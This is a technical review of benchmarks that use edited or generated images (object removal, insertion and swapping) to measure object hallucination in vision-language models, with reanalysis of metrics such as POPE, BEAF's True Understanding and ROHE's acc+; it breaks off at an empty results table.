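# Edited and generated images as tests of object hallucination in vision-language models

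## Object hallucination and the case for altered images

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and answers in text. Object hallucination occurs when the model reports an object that the image does not contain. For example, if a photograph shows a desk with a monitor but no keyboard, a model asked whether there is a keyboard may say yes, because desks with monitors nearly always have one. *AutoHallusion* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) uses this scene, with the mouse also missing, as an example of a picture that breaks an expectation. Models also make this mistake on images that were not designed to cause it. One caption in *Beyond Visual Enhancement* (2026) lists "a desktop computer monitor, a keyboard, and a mouse" on a desk that has no mouse.

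A model can give a false yes, reporting an object that is absent, or a false no, denying an object that is present, such as an octopus somebody has put on the desk. Only the false yes is a hallucination in the strict sense, but if a test ignores false noes, a model can get a perfect score by answering no to everything. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) also separates answers that contradict the image from answers that contradict world knowledge. Reporting a keyboard on a desk that has none contradicts only the image. The answer fits what people know about desks, so it sounds plausible to someone who can't see the picture.

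### How a model arrives at an answer

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, describe the usual design. A vision encoder turns the image into a row of feature vectors, in many models one for each small patch of the picture. A mapping network converts those vectors into embeddings, which are lists of numbers in the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image embeddings $k_1,\dots,k_n$, followed by the embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_m$ of the question, and computes

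$$P(t_{m+1} \mid k_1,\dots,k_n,\; t_1,\dots,t_m),$$

a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An existence question is a yes-or-no question of the form "Is there a dog in the image?", and here the answer depends on whether "Yes" or "No" comes out as more probable. For a caption, the model picks a token, adds it to the input and repeats the calculation.

That calculation does not separate the sources of an answer. A "yes" to the keyboard question can come from patches that show a keyboard, from context or from memory, and the output is the same in each case. Context includes the monitor, the wording of the question and any words the model has already written. Memory means the regularities the model learned in training. Context and memory usually work together, since a monitor suggests a keyboard only to a system that has learned the association.

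Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, separated these sources in captioning systems that predate today's vision-language models. For each hallucinated word, they checked whether an image-only model would have predicted it, and whether a language model would have predicted it from the preceding words alone. One system captioned a picture "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", though there was no fork. The image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Across their experiments, the systems that hallucinated more tended to make this language-driven kind of mistake.

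*NoLan* (2026) reports similar evidence for a newer design, LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. It tested the model's vision encoder by itself on existence questions on which the full model had hallucinated, and the encoder could tell with high accuracy whether the object was there. The information was therefore present in the model but did not determine its answer, at least for the randomly chosen absent objects in that experiment.

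The main suspected cause of object hallucination is co-occurrence, or how often two objects appear in the same image in a dataset. According to *Symbal* (2026), false mentions of a printer in model-written captions are 121 times more likely when the picture contains a computer monitor. But monitors are usually in offices, so this figure cannot separate the monitor's influence from the room's.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) examined pictures with dining tables from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. For the four models analysed, more than half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with a dining table. But the ten most common objects in MS-COCO overall accounted for about half of all hallucinations, so the table's presence may have had little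 effect.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, tried to separate the causes by asking several questions about each photograph. InternVL3.5-8B (2025) recognised 98.6% of present objects and correctly rejected 94.1% of absent objects unrelated to the scene. For absent objects that usually accompany what is in the picture, correct rejections fell to 64.9%. When the question assumed the absent object was there, such as by asking for the colour of a chair when there was no chair, the model rejected the premise only 41.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) did better on these two harder kinds of question, at 81.5% and 64.8%, but its scores fell in the same order.

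Learned co-occurrence probably explains much of the drop on plausible objects, as Khayatan and colleagues argue, but some of it could be ordinary misrecognition, because objects that belong in a scene often resemble other things in it. In their example from a baseball game, the plausible absent object is a baseball cap, which looks a lot like a batting helmet. Also, automatic tools checked that the objects were absent, and such tools tend to miss small, plausible objects.

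### The two standard tests

Rohrbach and colleagues built CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) to score captions. A program picks out the words that name any of COCO's 80 object types, with the help of a list of synonyms. It compares them with the objects that human annotators either outlined in the photograph or mentioned in captions of their own. Two ratios come out:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

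$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose the caption is "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the image has no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is absent, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ for this caption is 1. Both ratios count mentions of absent objects, the caption equivalent of a false yes, but not objects that a caption leaves out.

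CHAIR scores are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Li and colleagues found that the 2023 version of LLaVA had a $\text{CHAIR}_s$ of 32.7% when they asked for "a short caption" and 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description". Researchers still use the measure, but *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens, so its scores are not comparable with those of 2018 or 2023.

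This instability led Li and colleagues to drop captions and ask existence questions instead. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 photographs from COCO's validation set, each with more than three labelled objects. It puts six questions to the model about each photograph, three on present objects and three on absent ones. Three different rules supply the absent objects:

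- Random: any objects that the image does not contain.
- Popular: the three most frequent objects in the whole dataset that this image lacks.
- Adversarial: the three absent objects that most often co-occur with the objects in the image. On a desk with a monitor and no keyboard, the keyboard is an obvious candidate.

Half of the questions concern present objects, so the share of "yes" answers is the average of the recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms) and the false-yes rate. The false-yes rate can therefore be calculated from the published results. For InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023, it is about 16% on random objects, 31% on popular ones and 45% on adversarial ones. The false-no rate stays between 6% and 7% in all three settings, so the harder settings raise only the false-yes rate, as would be expected if the model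 relied on co-occurrence.

LLaVA answered yes to more than 95% of the questions in every setting, yet its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and POPE's main metric) was 67 to 69. A model that always answers yes gets 66.7, so an F1 score is of little use without the share of yes answers.

POPE now has 27,000 questions over three image collections, and papers from 2026 still report results on it, often for old models. In *Mask What Matters*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026) ran it on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, both from 2023. They used a corrected set of labels for the COCO part because some of the originals were wrong. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue that the best current models have nearly saturated tests like POPE.

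### What ordinary photographs leave open

Both tests rely on COCO, and so does a lot of training. Li and colleagues note that the instruction data for 2023 models (the example questions and answers that teach a model to follow requests) came mostly from COCO images. More recently, *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 160,000 yes-or-no pairs from COCO photographs and then measured its progress on POPE. A better score after that training could reflect better use of the image, or practice with the question format and the 80 object types. There is evidence that such familiarity inflates COCO scores.

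Captioning systems also seem to hallucinate less when the combinations of objects are familiar. Rohrbach and colleagues tested systems on a split of COCO in which no pair of objects in the test captions appears in the training captions. For a system named TopDown, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. The comparison is rough because the system also trained on a different set of photographs for each figure.

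The other problem, which more photographs would not fix, is that a model can infer one object from another that appears with it. If every picture in a collection shows either both a monitor and a keyboard or neither, a model that answers "yes" to the keyboard question whenever there is a monitor will always be right without using the keyboard's pixels. Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, make this objection to tests that vary only the question. POPE's adversarial setting avoids this problem when the collection includes a desk with a monitor and no keyboard. But that desk will differ from the other desks in clutter, lighting and camera angle, any of which could account for a different answer.

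This is the reason for using a counterfactual pair, which is two images meant to differ only in one object, usually an original and its edited version. Moon and colleagues give the example of a photograph with an apple in it. If the apple is removed and a model is asked "Is there an apple?" about both versions, its answer should change from yes to no. If the model says yes both times, it is wrong about the edited picture, and its correct answer on the original looks like a guess from the surroundings. A test using only the original would have counted that guess as a success. If the model says no both times, it is wrong about the original, and its correct answer on the edited picture deserves no credit either.

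### How researchers alter the image

Inpainting fills a masked region of an image with content that fits its surroundings. Moon and colleagues traced an object's outline with one program (SAM), widened the outline slightly, and filled the hole with another (LaMa). Many other projects use a diffusion model for this step. Such a model learns to predict the noise that has been added to photographs. To make a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by text or an existing image. It can generate a whole scene from a sentence or change only the masked region. Some newer editors take a written instruction such as "remove the mouse", but they may also change areas outside the requested edit.

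Inpainting tools can share the bias these tests are meant to expose, because they also learned from photographs. They are built to fill a gap with whatever usually belongs there, such as a keyboard in front of a monitor. *Visual Jenga* (2025) shows examples in which Adobe Firefly, a commercial image editor, was meant to erase an object but replaced it with a new one, prompted by the shadow the old one had left.

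The altered images come from four operations: removing an object, inserting one, swapping one for another, and generating a whole scene. They do not all expose the same error, and insertion takes up two rows of the table because its two forms expose opposite ones:

| Operation | Example | Question | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Erase the keyboard in front of a monitor | Is there a keyboard? | False yes |
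| Insert an odd object | Put an octopus in front of the monitor | Is there an octopus? | False no |
| Insert one of a usual pair | Add a coffee maker but no coffee beans | Are there coffee beans? | False yes |
| Swap | Replace the keyboard with an octopus | Is there a keyboard? Is there an octopus? | False yes on the keyboard, false no on the octopus |
| Generate | Make a new scene with a monitor, an octopus and no keyboard | Any of the above | Either |

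Recent models still often answer wrongly about objects that have been removed from an image. Zhou and colleagues took real photographs, erased one of two things that commonly appear together, and asked about the missing one. Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model, answered 48.0% of the questions correctly, and Qwen3-VL-32B answered 64.5%. These scores are not false-yes rates, because the questions include multiple-choice and open ones, some of them deliberately misleading. One asks what material a skateboard's wheels are made of, after the wheels have been erased. Zhou and colleagues avoided fully generated scenes on the grounds that these may not represent real photographs well. A generated scene also has no original to compare it with, unless the researchers make the images in pairs.

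Three problems can undermine a test that uses edited images. First, the label may be wrong. If an edit fails to remove a keyboard, a model that correctly reports the keyboard is scored as hallucinating, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that failed steps in their pipeline can make the labels unreliable. Second, the edit may leave artifacts, such as a shadow or the tail of an erased cat, and the model may respond to those. Third, the image may not be entirely new to the model, because an edited COCO photograph keeps most of the pixels of an original that may have been in the training data.

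## Removing an object and asking the question again

Removing an object produces the simplest counterfactual pair to score, because the correct answer always changes from yes to no. The main example is BEAF, the 2024 benchmark by Moon and colleagues.

### Making the BEAF images

The team took 500 photographs from COCO's validation set, the same split that POPE uses. In each edit they erased every object of one type, such as all the carrots in a picture. COCO's own object outlines are rough polygons that often miss part of the object, and whatever they miss stays in the image. So the team gave SAM only COCO's bounding boxes, the rectangles drawn around each object. SAM traced new outlines, which were then widened, and LaMa filled them in.

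LaMa is an inpainting network from 2022 that does not use diffusion. Moon and colleagues chose it over the diffusion models of the time because they found it better at removing objects, though they give no scores for the comparison. Winter, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectDrop*, offer a likely explanation. When a diffusion model inpaints, it draws new values for the object's pixels $X_o$ from the distribution

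$$P(X_o \mid X_s = x_s),$$

where $x_s$ is everything outside the mask. Suppose the mask fits tightly around a dog. The dog's shadow is then part of $x_s$, and the most probable thing to find next to a dog's shadow is a dog. A bigger mask would cover the shadow, but it would also hide parts of the scene that the tool then has to make up.

LaMa also left shadows behind, so people had to sort its output. Moon, Nam and colleagues give the rules in *Supplementary Material for “BEAF”*. Annotators accepted clean edits, sent images for repair if a shadow or a piece of the object remained, and rejected edits where the object was too large or the surroundings gave too little information to fill the gap. In one rejected edit, a dog still seemed to be lying on the erased sofa. In another, the erased area still looked like a table.

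Annotators then retouched the repairable images by hand. The result was 1,727 edited images, or three to four for each photograph.

BEAF excludes large objects, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would detect that a sofa is missing. If a missing sofa is easier to detect than a missing vase, the published scores are somewhat worse than they would be for objects in general.

Moon and colleagues ask the model about present and absent objects taken from POPE, using both the original and the edited images. This gives 26,118 image-question pairs, about 12 per image. The correct answer is "no" for 68% of the pairs.

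### Scoring two answers together

Take only the questions about an object that an edit removed. Each one yields two answers, one for the original and one for the edited version. Let $N$ be the number of such pairs of answers, and let $n(\text{yes},\text{no})$ be the number in which the model said yes about the original and no about the edit. Moon and colleagues define True Understanding (TU), Ignorance (IG) and two kinds of Stubbornness (SB) in a way that comes to this:

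$$\text{TU} = 100\cdot\frac{n(\text{yes},\text{no})}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{IG} = 100\cdot\frac{n(\text{no},\text{yes})}{N}$$

$$\text{SB}_p = 100\cdot\frac{n(\text{yes},\text{yes})}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{SB}_n = 100\cdot\frac{n(\text{no},\text{no})}{N}$$

The names are more ambitious than the measurements. "True Understanding" means only that both answers were right. Since every pair of answers falls into exactly one of the four groups, the scores add up to 100. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the larger of two LLaVA-1.5 versions in the test, they are

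$$24.3 + 0.2 + 72.0 + 3.5 = 100.$$

The rate of yes answers follows from the same numbers. On the original images, the model answers yes in the TU and $\text{SB}_p$ cases, which total 96.3% (the published figure is 96.4%, a rounding difference). On the edited images, it answers yes in the $\text{SB}_p$ and IG cases, which total 72.2%. A perfect model would go from 100% to 0%. The object is absent from every edited image, so 72.2% is also the false-yes rate.

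A model that flipped a coin for every answer would get 25 on each of the four scores. LLaVA-1.5-13B does slightly worse than that on True Understanding, but it isn't guessing at random, because its Ignorance score is only 0.2. It recognises almost every object that is present, and still answers yes when asked about most of them after they have been removed.

A model that always answers yes puts every pair into $\text{SB}_p$, and one that always answers no puts every pair into $\text{SB}_n$, so both get a True Understanding of zero. The metric therefore avoids the problem that a constant yes causes for POPE's F1 score.

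The fourth measure, Indecision (ID), covers the questions about objects that the edit did not touch. Here the answer should stay the same. With $M$ pairs of answers of this kind, and $m$ counting them in the same way as $n$ above,

$$\text{ID} = 100\cdot\frac{m(\text{yes},\text{no}) + m(\text{no},\text{yes})}{M}.$$

LLaVA-1.5-13B changed its answer in 6.4% of these cases. Some of these changes may be reactions to signs of editing, so Indecision (ID) is also a partial check on artifacts. It means little by itself because a model that always says yes gets a perfect score of zero. Moon and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of TU and $100-\text{ID}$, which is 38.6 for this model.

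### Why ordinary accuracy looks so much better

The same model has an accuracy of 74.9% over the whole of BEAF, three times its True Understanding. Most of that difference comes from questions that don't test a removal. Each edited image lacks one type of object, so only about 1,727 of the 26,118 questions, or 7%, are about an object missing because of an edit. The rest are about objects that are in both versions or in neither. "No" is also the correct answer to 68% of the questions, so a model could reach that accuracy by always answering no.

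The rest of the gap comes from requiring both answers in a pair to be right. On the removed-object questions alone, LLaVA-1.5-13B answers correctly for 96.4% of the original images and 27.8% of the edited ones, an average of 62%. That is higher than 24.3%, but always answering "yes" would score 50%. For most of the originals it gets right, the model still answers "yes" after the object is removed.

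The table gives results for all six models Moon and colleagues tested, all from 2023. The two error columns follow from the published yes-rates and cover only questions about removed objects.

| Model | True Understanding | False yes on edited images (%) | False no on originals (%) | Indecision | Accuracy on all of BEAF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra-7B | 52.7 | 31.6 | 16.1 | 5.7 | 84.5 |
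| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.5 | 51.9 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 82.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.6 | 61.4 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 79.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 24.6 | 72.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.3 | 72.2 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 74.9 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 11.1 | 84.7 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 71.5 |

Shikra scores well above the other models on True Understanding, at 52.7. This may be partly because it answers "no" more readily than most of them, but a comparison with InstructBLIP-7B suggests that this isn't the only reason. The two models deny present objects about equally often, but InstructBLIP-7B wrongly answers "yes" on 51.9% of the edited images, compared with 31.6% for Shikra. Their ordinary accuracy differs by only 2.5 points. Moon and colleagues credit Shikra's training, which included object locations. That is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the models also differ in other ways.

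Larger language models didn't improve True Understanding, which was lower for the 13B version in both families with two sizes. General skill at answering questions about pictures doesn't reliably predict True Understanding either. mPLUG-Owl2 had the best published score of the group on VQAv2, a broad test of that skill, but the lowest True Understanding of the 7B models.

A score that requires two right answers will tend to fall faster than accuracy, which weakens one argument for the new metric. In the supplement, Moon and colleagues show that as the number of objects in a scene grows, Shikra's True Understanding falls about twice as fast as its accuracy. They take this as a sign that True Understanding is the better calibrated measure. But if each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the other, both are right with probability $p^2$, which falls twice as fast as $p$ near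 $p=1$.

A model can also do better on the paired questions and still hallucinate more in captions. When Moon and colleagues asked the models to describe the BEAF images, 77.0% of Shikra's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 67.5% for InstructBLIP-7B, which had done much worse on the paired questions. In one example from the supplement, the edit removed the traffic lights from a street with a trolley car. Three of the four open models still described traffic lights, but GPT-4 did not.

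### The same test with other photographs

He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a larger set of pairs called ROHE. They used COCO's 2017 validation set because photographs in the 2014 one may have been used for training. In each photograph, they picked objects that occur only once and erased them with LaMa. Human reviewers kept an edit only if no trace of the object remained and a person could tell that it was absent. This left 5,504 pairs.

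ROHE has two scores. The first, acc, is the share of originals on which the model correctly says yes. The second, acc+, is the share of pairs on which it is right both times, so it is True Understanding under another name. Subtracting acc+ from acc gives the share of pairs on which the model says yes both times, the equivalent of $\text{SB}_p$. Here are seven of the 13 models, all from 2023 or 2024:

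| Model | Right on the original (%) | Right on both (%) | Yes both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey-Chat | 86.0 | 68.2 | 17.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 95.9 | 67.1 | 28.8 |
| SPHINX-1k | 98.3 | 53.7 | 44.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.8 | 39.2 | 60.6 |
| SPHINX | 98.6 | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 99.9 | 27.5 | 72.4 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 99.2 | 9.3 | 89.9 |

BEAF reports an $\text{SB}_p$ of 61.3 for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 72.0 for LLaVA-1.5 13B, both within a point of ROHE's figures. So the result doesn't depend on one team's choice of photographs or annotators, though it could still depend on LaMa, which both teams used.

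Two of the best models, Monkey-Chat and LLaVA-1.6-34B, have almost the same acc+, but Monkey-Chat denies 14% of the objects that are present and LLaVA-1.6-34B only 4%. He and colleagues argue that higher image resolution helps because it gives the language model more detail. The SPHINX results fit this, as the standard version scores 37.6% and the version that takes larger images scores 53.7%.

Scores also vary a lot by type of object. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right on both images for 74.6% of animals and 70.4% of people, but for only 25.5% of sports equipment and 12.5% of appliances. Balls and ovens appear in very predictable scenes, so a model that relies on co-occurrence would show roughly this pattern. The 13B version said yes to 99.9% of the sports objects that were present, so if some, such as tennis balls, were too small for it to see, it was guessing those from the scene too.

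He and colleagues attribute the problem to training that teaches models what is in a picture but rarely what is absent. They tested this with a new training method, oDPO, which removes from an image the object mentioned most often in a conversation about that image. Training then makes the conversation's answer more probable with the original image than with the altered one. With 19,000 examples, oDPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's acc+ from 39.2% to 61.7%. Standard preference training on the same data, which compares a good answer with a bad one without changing the image, left acc+ almost unchanged at 38.9%.

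Both the training and the test involve erased objects, so the model may partly have learned what an erased patch looks like. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share of captions with a hallucinated object also fell, from 53.3% to 34.3%, on a separate benchmark of ordinary captioning.

### Lists, relationships and counts

An existence question names the object, and the name itself may prompt a yes. Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Magic, MERLIM*, avoided this by asking models to list the objects in an image. Their main example is a photograph of a tennis racquet near a child's leg. InstructBLIP lists the racquet, and lists it again after the racquet is edited out. Villa and colleagues call this a hidden hallucination, meaning an answer that counts as correct on the original image but isn't based on the part of the image that would justify it.

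MERLIM is a much bigger and more automated benchmark than BEAF. It has 31,373 edited images made from 4,183 COCO photographs. Each edit removes a single object, so a picture with three chairs still has two. This keeps the change small, but most edits don't change the answer to a question like "Is there a chair?". MERLIM therefore tests for hidden hallucinations using the 5,608 edited images in which the erased object was the only one of its kind.

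The edits use COCO's own outlines, which Moon and colleagues rejected as too rough, and an inpainting network called MAT. Villa and colleagues checked that the edits did not change the overall look of the images much. Still, if any piece of an object were left behind, a model that correctly mentioned the object would appear to be hallucinating.

They compared precision, the share of listed objects that are really in the image, before and after removal. All 11 models, which date from 2023 and 2024, lost precision. The largest losses were among the five models with precision near or above 50% on the original images, which lost 8.05% on average. This drop looks small next to BEAF's numbers because each edit removes only one of the many objects in a list. For example, a model that lists ten objects, five of them correctly, would go from 50% to 40% if it repeated the same list after one of those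 five was removed.

Villa and colleagues conclude that the best models are the most affected by hidden hallucinations. Some of this effect is probably due to the way it is measured, since a model that never mentioned an object has no correct mention to lose when the object is removed. The drop in precision does show that models often still mention an object they had correctly named after it is removed, but it is less convincing as a way to rank models.

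MERLIM also has yes-or-no questions about relationships, such as "Does the child have a tennis racquet?". If a picture contains several objects of the same kind, the question could refer to any of them. To avoid this, MERLIM replaces the noun with something that isn't in the picture, chosen either at random or by ChatGPT to sound plausible. Accuracy on original and edited images differed by an average of 7.5 points with random nouns and 16.2 with plausible ones. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 62.1% to 24.9% on the plausible set.

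Qwen-VL-Chat seems to do far better, with accuracy falling only from 81.4% to 76.8%. But Villa and colleagues also asked each question in a negated form, such as "Does the child not have a tennis racquet?", and on the edited images Qwen-VL-Chat answered only 4.7% of these correctly. A model that answers "no" to nearly everything would get similar results, because "no" is right for the plain question about a missing racquet and wrong for the negated one. Kosmos-2 has the opposite pattern, with 4.4% on the plain questions and 94.0% on the negated ones, which fits a model that nearly always answers "yes". A small drop after removal can therefore come from a habit of answering "no", and a second question is needed to detect it.

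In the counting task, removing an object should lower the correct count by exactly one. Every model's average error was larger on the edited images than on the originals. One would expect this if the models estimate a typical number for the scene and then fail to adjust it.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

BEAF's published scores describe models from 2023, and newer models are better at many visual tasks. For more recent systems, the closest equivalent is Relational Erasure, the task in ReactBench (2026) that Zhou and colleagues designed around co-occurrence. BEAF and ROHE remove whatever COCO happens to label. Relational Erasure instead begins with the statistics of Visual Genome, a collection of photographs whose labels include relationships between objects. Each relationship is a triplet

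$$\mathcal{T} = \langle o_i, \mathcal{R}, o_j \rangle,$$

such as a skateboard, "has" and wheels. Zhou and colleagues picked triplets that are frequent overall and whose two objects tend to occur together, then erased one of the two. A vision-language model wrote the editing instruction, an image editor carried it out, and people checked the results. There are 1,595 images with 12 questions each.

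The results suggest that progress has been slow and uneven. LLaVA-1.6-7B, from early 2024, scored 29.3%, so newer models have clearly improved. But Qwen3.5-27B scored 48.0%, below the 50.1% of Qwen3-VL-4B, a far smaller model from the previous generation. Qwen3.5-27B reached 79.9% on another ReactBench task, finding the difference between two images. Newer models seem to have become much better at seeing small changes between two images, but to have improved less at noticing that an expected object is missing from a single image.

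Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made no consistent difference. It lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 64.5% to 58.9% and raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's from 29.3% to 43.8%.

The style of the question mattered more. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 61.5% on yes-or-no questions, 50.4% on multiple choice and 22.1% on short answers. Models got 31.6% right on the hardest questions, which offered two wrong options, such as whether the area beneath the skateboard contains wheels or chicken wings. A model that picks "wheels" may be hallucinating, or it may be choosing because the question seems to require one of the two answers.

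More surprisingly, accuracy was highest, at 69.3%, on questions that began with a reminder of what is normal, such as that skateboards typically have four wheels. Zhou and colleagues had meant the reminders to mislead the models, but suspect that they led to more cautious answers instead.

To find out why the models answered wrongly, Zhou and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by the reasoning the models wrote before answering. The reasoning went from the general scene to the missing object in 34.8% of cases, from an activity to something normally involved in it in 33.2%, and from a whole to its missing part in 26.9%. This fits the co-occurrence account. But a model's written reasoning may not be how it arrived at the answer, so these shares are best read as describing the explanations rather than the causes of the errors.

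*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPEv2, a benchmark that uses images from the models' own training data with certain objects masked. The team, which includes several of the researchers behind POPE, finds that current models suffer from what it calls training bias. Masking an object avoids the risk that an inpainting tool will put a similar one back, but it may also make the alteration more obvious.

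### What removal tools can do now

Object-removal tools have improved since Moon and colleagues chose LaMa. Google's ObjectDrop was an important step because Winter and colleagues trained it on real photographs of scenes with and without an object. Professional photographers put a camera on a tripod, photographed a scene, took one object away and photographed the scene again with the same lighting. They made 2,500 of these pairs. Because the photographers changed nothing else, any other difference between the two photographs, such as a missing shadow or reflection, was a result of removing the object.

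Winter and colleagues then trained an existing diffusion model to produce the second photograph from the first, given a mask of the object. Unlike ordinary inpainting, their method keeps the masked pixels as input, which helps with see-through objects and imprecise masks. Without the extra training, the model replaced the object with a similar one. The results began to look good at around 1,000 training pairs. The trained model could also remove objects too large to move by hand, such as buildings.

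After the research was finished, the team photographed 100 more scenes with and without the object, and compared each edit with the real photograph of the scene without it. ObjectDrop's edits were closer to the real photographs than those of plain inpainting on all four similarity measures. On the measure based on features from the vision model DINO, ObjectDrop scored 0.948 and inpainting 0.876. In a separate study, 50 participants preferred ObjectDrop's removals to those of Emu Edit, a general editor that follows written instructions, 64.1% of the time.

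A more recent comparison comes from research on self-driving cars. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, wanted to erase objects such as vehicles from camera footage to see whether driving models would react. To choose a tool, they had five people rate a sample of 100 edits by three candidates on a scale from 1 to 5:

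| What people rated | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism of the edited frame on its own | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Removal of the object and quality of the filled area | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Removal of shadows, reflections and glare | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
| Preservation of everything else | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |
| Average | 3.40 | 3.65 | 4.61 |

ObjectClear's lead is widest on shadows and reflections, which were a main reason BEAF needed so much repair by hand. It can alter pixels outside the mask when they show an effect of the object. The other two keep more closely to the mask, and DiffuEraser is also built for a different task, keeping the filled area steady between video frames.

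The ratings come from road scenes and a small sample, so they may not hold for kitchens and desks. They also measure only what people can see, and a vision encoder might detect changes that people can't. Even with the best of the three tools, Manalu and colleagues checked the final images again and excluded those that still showed signs of the object, such as the red glow of a removed vehicle's taillight.

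## Inserting or swapping an object to break the usual context

Removal tests catch only false yeses. If models rely on context, they should also give false noes about objects that are unexpected in a scene, such as an octopus on a desk. Testing for this requires inserting such an object into the image.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues built AutoHallusion, an automated pipeline that creates these tests without hand-picked cases. It probes which objects a particular model associates with a scene, creates an image that violates those associations, and then questions the model about the image.

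### Choosing the object

The pipeline starts with a scene full of related objects. In the synthetic version, the tested model is given the name of a scene, such as an office, and describes what is in it. An image generator, DALL-E 3, then draws the scene from that description. In the real-world version, the scene is one of 126 photographs from COCO's validation set. An object detector, OWL-ViT, then checks which objects are really in the picture.

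The same model then receives a text-only prompt, which Chen and colleagues quote in their survey. The prompt names an object in the picture and asks what to insert or remove under a given strategy. The model gets no image at this stage, so its answer reflects what it learned in training.

Wu and colleagues describe the choice of object with a distance. Write $C$ for the set of objects in the scene and $q$ for a candidate. Tell the model that the scene contains $c$, ask whether it also contains $q$, and let $d(c,q)$ be the distance between the model's answer and the statement that $q$ is there. The distance is small if the model expects $q$ alongside $c$, and large if it doesn't. Each of the three strategies has its own rule for picking the target:

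| Strategy | Rule for the target $q^*$ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-object insertion | $\arg\max_{q}\sum_{c\in C} d(c,q)$ | The object the model least expects, given the whole scene |
| Paired insertion | $\arg\min_{q}\min_{c\in C} d(c,q)$ | The object with the closest tie to any one thing in the scene |
| Removal | $\arg\min_{q}\sum_{c\in C} d(c,q)$ | The object the model most expects, given the whole scene |

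Suppose the scene has a monitor, a desk and a coffee maker, and the distances for three candidates are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Monitor | Desk | Coffee maker | Sum | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Keyboard | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Coffee beans | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.75 | 0.05 |

Odd-object insertion adds the octopus, which has the largest sum, to the picture. Removal erases the keyboard, which has the smallest sum. Paired insertion uses the coffee beans because their distance to the coffee maker is very small. The pipeline inserts the coffee maker without the beans, then asks about the beans.

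The published formulas only make sense together if they measure the distance to the statement that $q$ is present. They are written with the distance to the "ground truth" about $q$, but the truth about an erased keyboard is that it's absent, and minimising the distance to that would pick objects the model already expects to be absent. The formulas also seem to be more of an ideal than a calculation, since in practice the model just names an object when prompted.

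### Editing and asking

To insert an object, the pipeline generates a picture of it or takes one of about 5,000 cut-outs from COCO photographs, removes the background and pastes the object into the scene. The pasted object is normally 200 pixels across in a scene 1,024 pixels across. To remove an object, the pipeline uses DALL-E 2's inpainting function.

The yes-or-no questions cover whether the target is in the image and where it is, such as to the left of the monitor. The pipeline uses several versions of each question. One version puts the model's own caption of the image before the question, because a caption that leaves out the octopus might make the model more likely to answer that it isn't there.

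### What a 97.7% success rate counts

Wu and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and early 2024. They report that AutoHallusion induced hallucinations at average rates of 97.7% on synthetic data and 98.7% on real-world data across the models and strategies. These rates are not the share of questions the models got wrong.

A case counts as a success if any answer contradicts the label or if any two answers contradict each other. This makes high success rates easy to reach, since a model that answers 30% of questions wrong at random would answer at least one of five wrong in 83% of cases.

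Counting contradictions still works when an edit has failed and the label is wrong. If a model says both that there is an octopus and that there isn't, one of those answers must be false. But the count doesn't show which kind of error the model made, and the change in wording may have caused the contradiction rather than anything in the picture.

A more ordinary measure comes from the fixed benchmark that Wu and colleagues assembled from their experiments after inspecting the cases by hand. These are the percentages of questions that each model answered correctly:

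| Model | All questions | Existence, synthetic | Existence, real | Position, synthetic | Position, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
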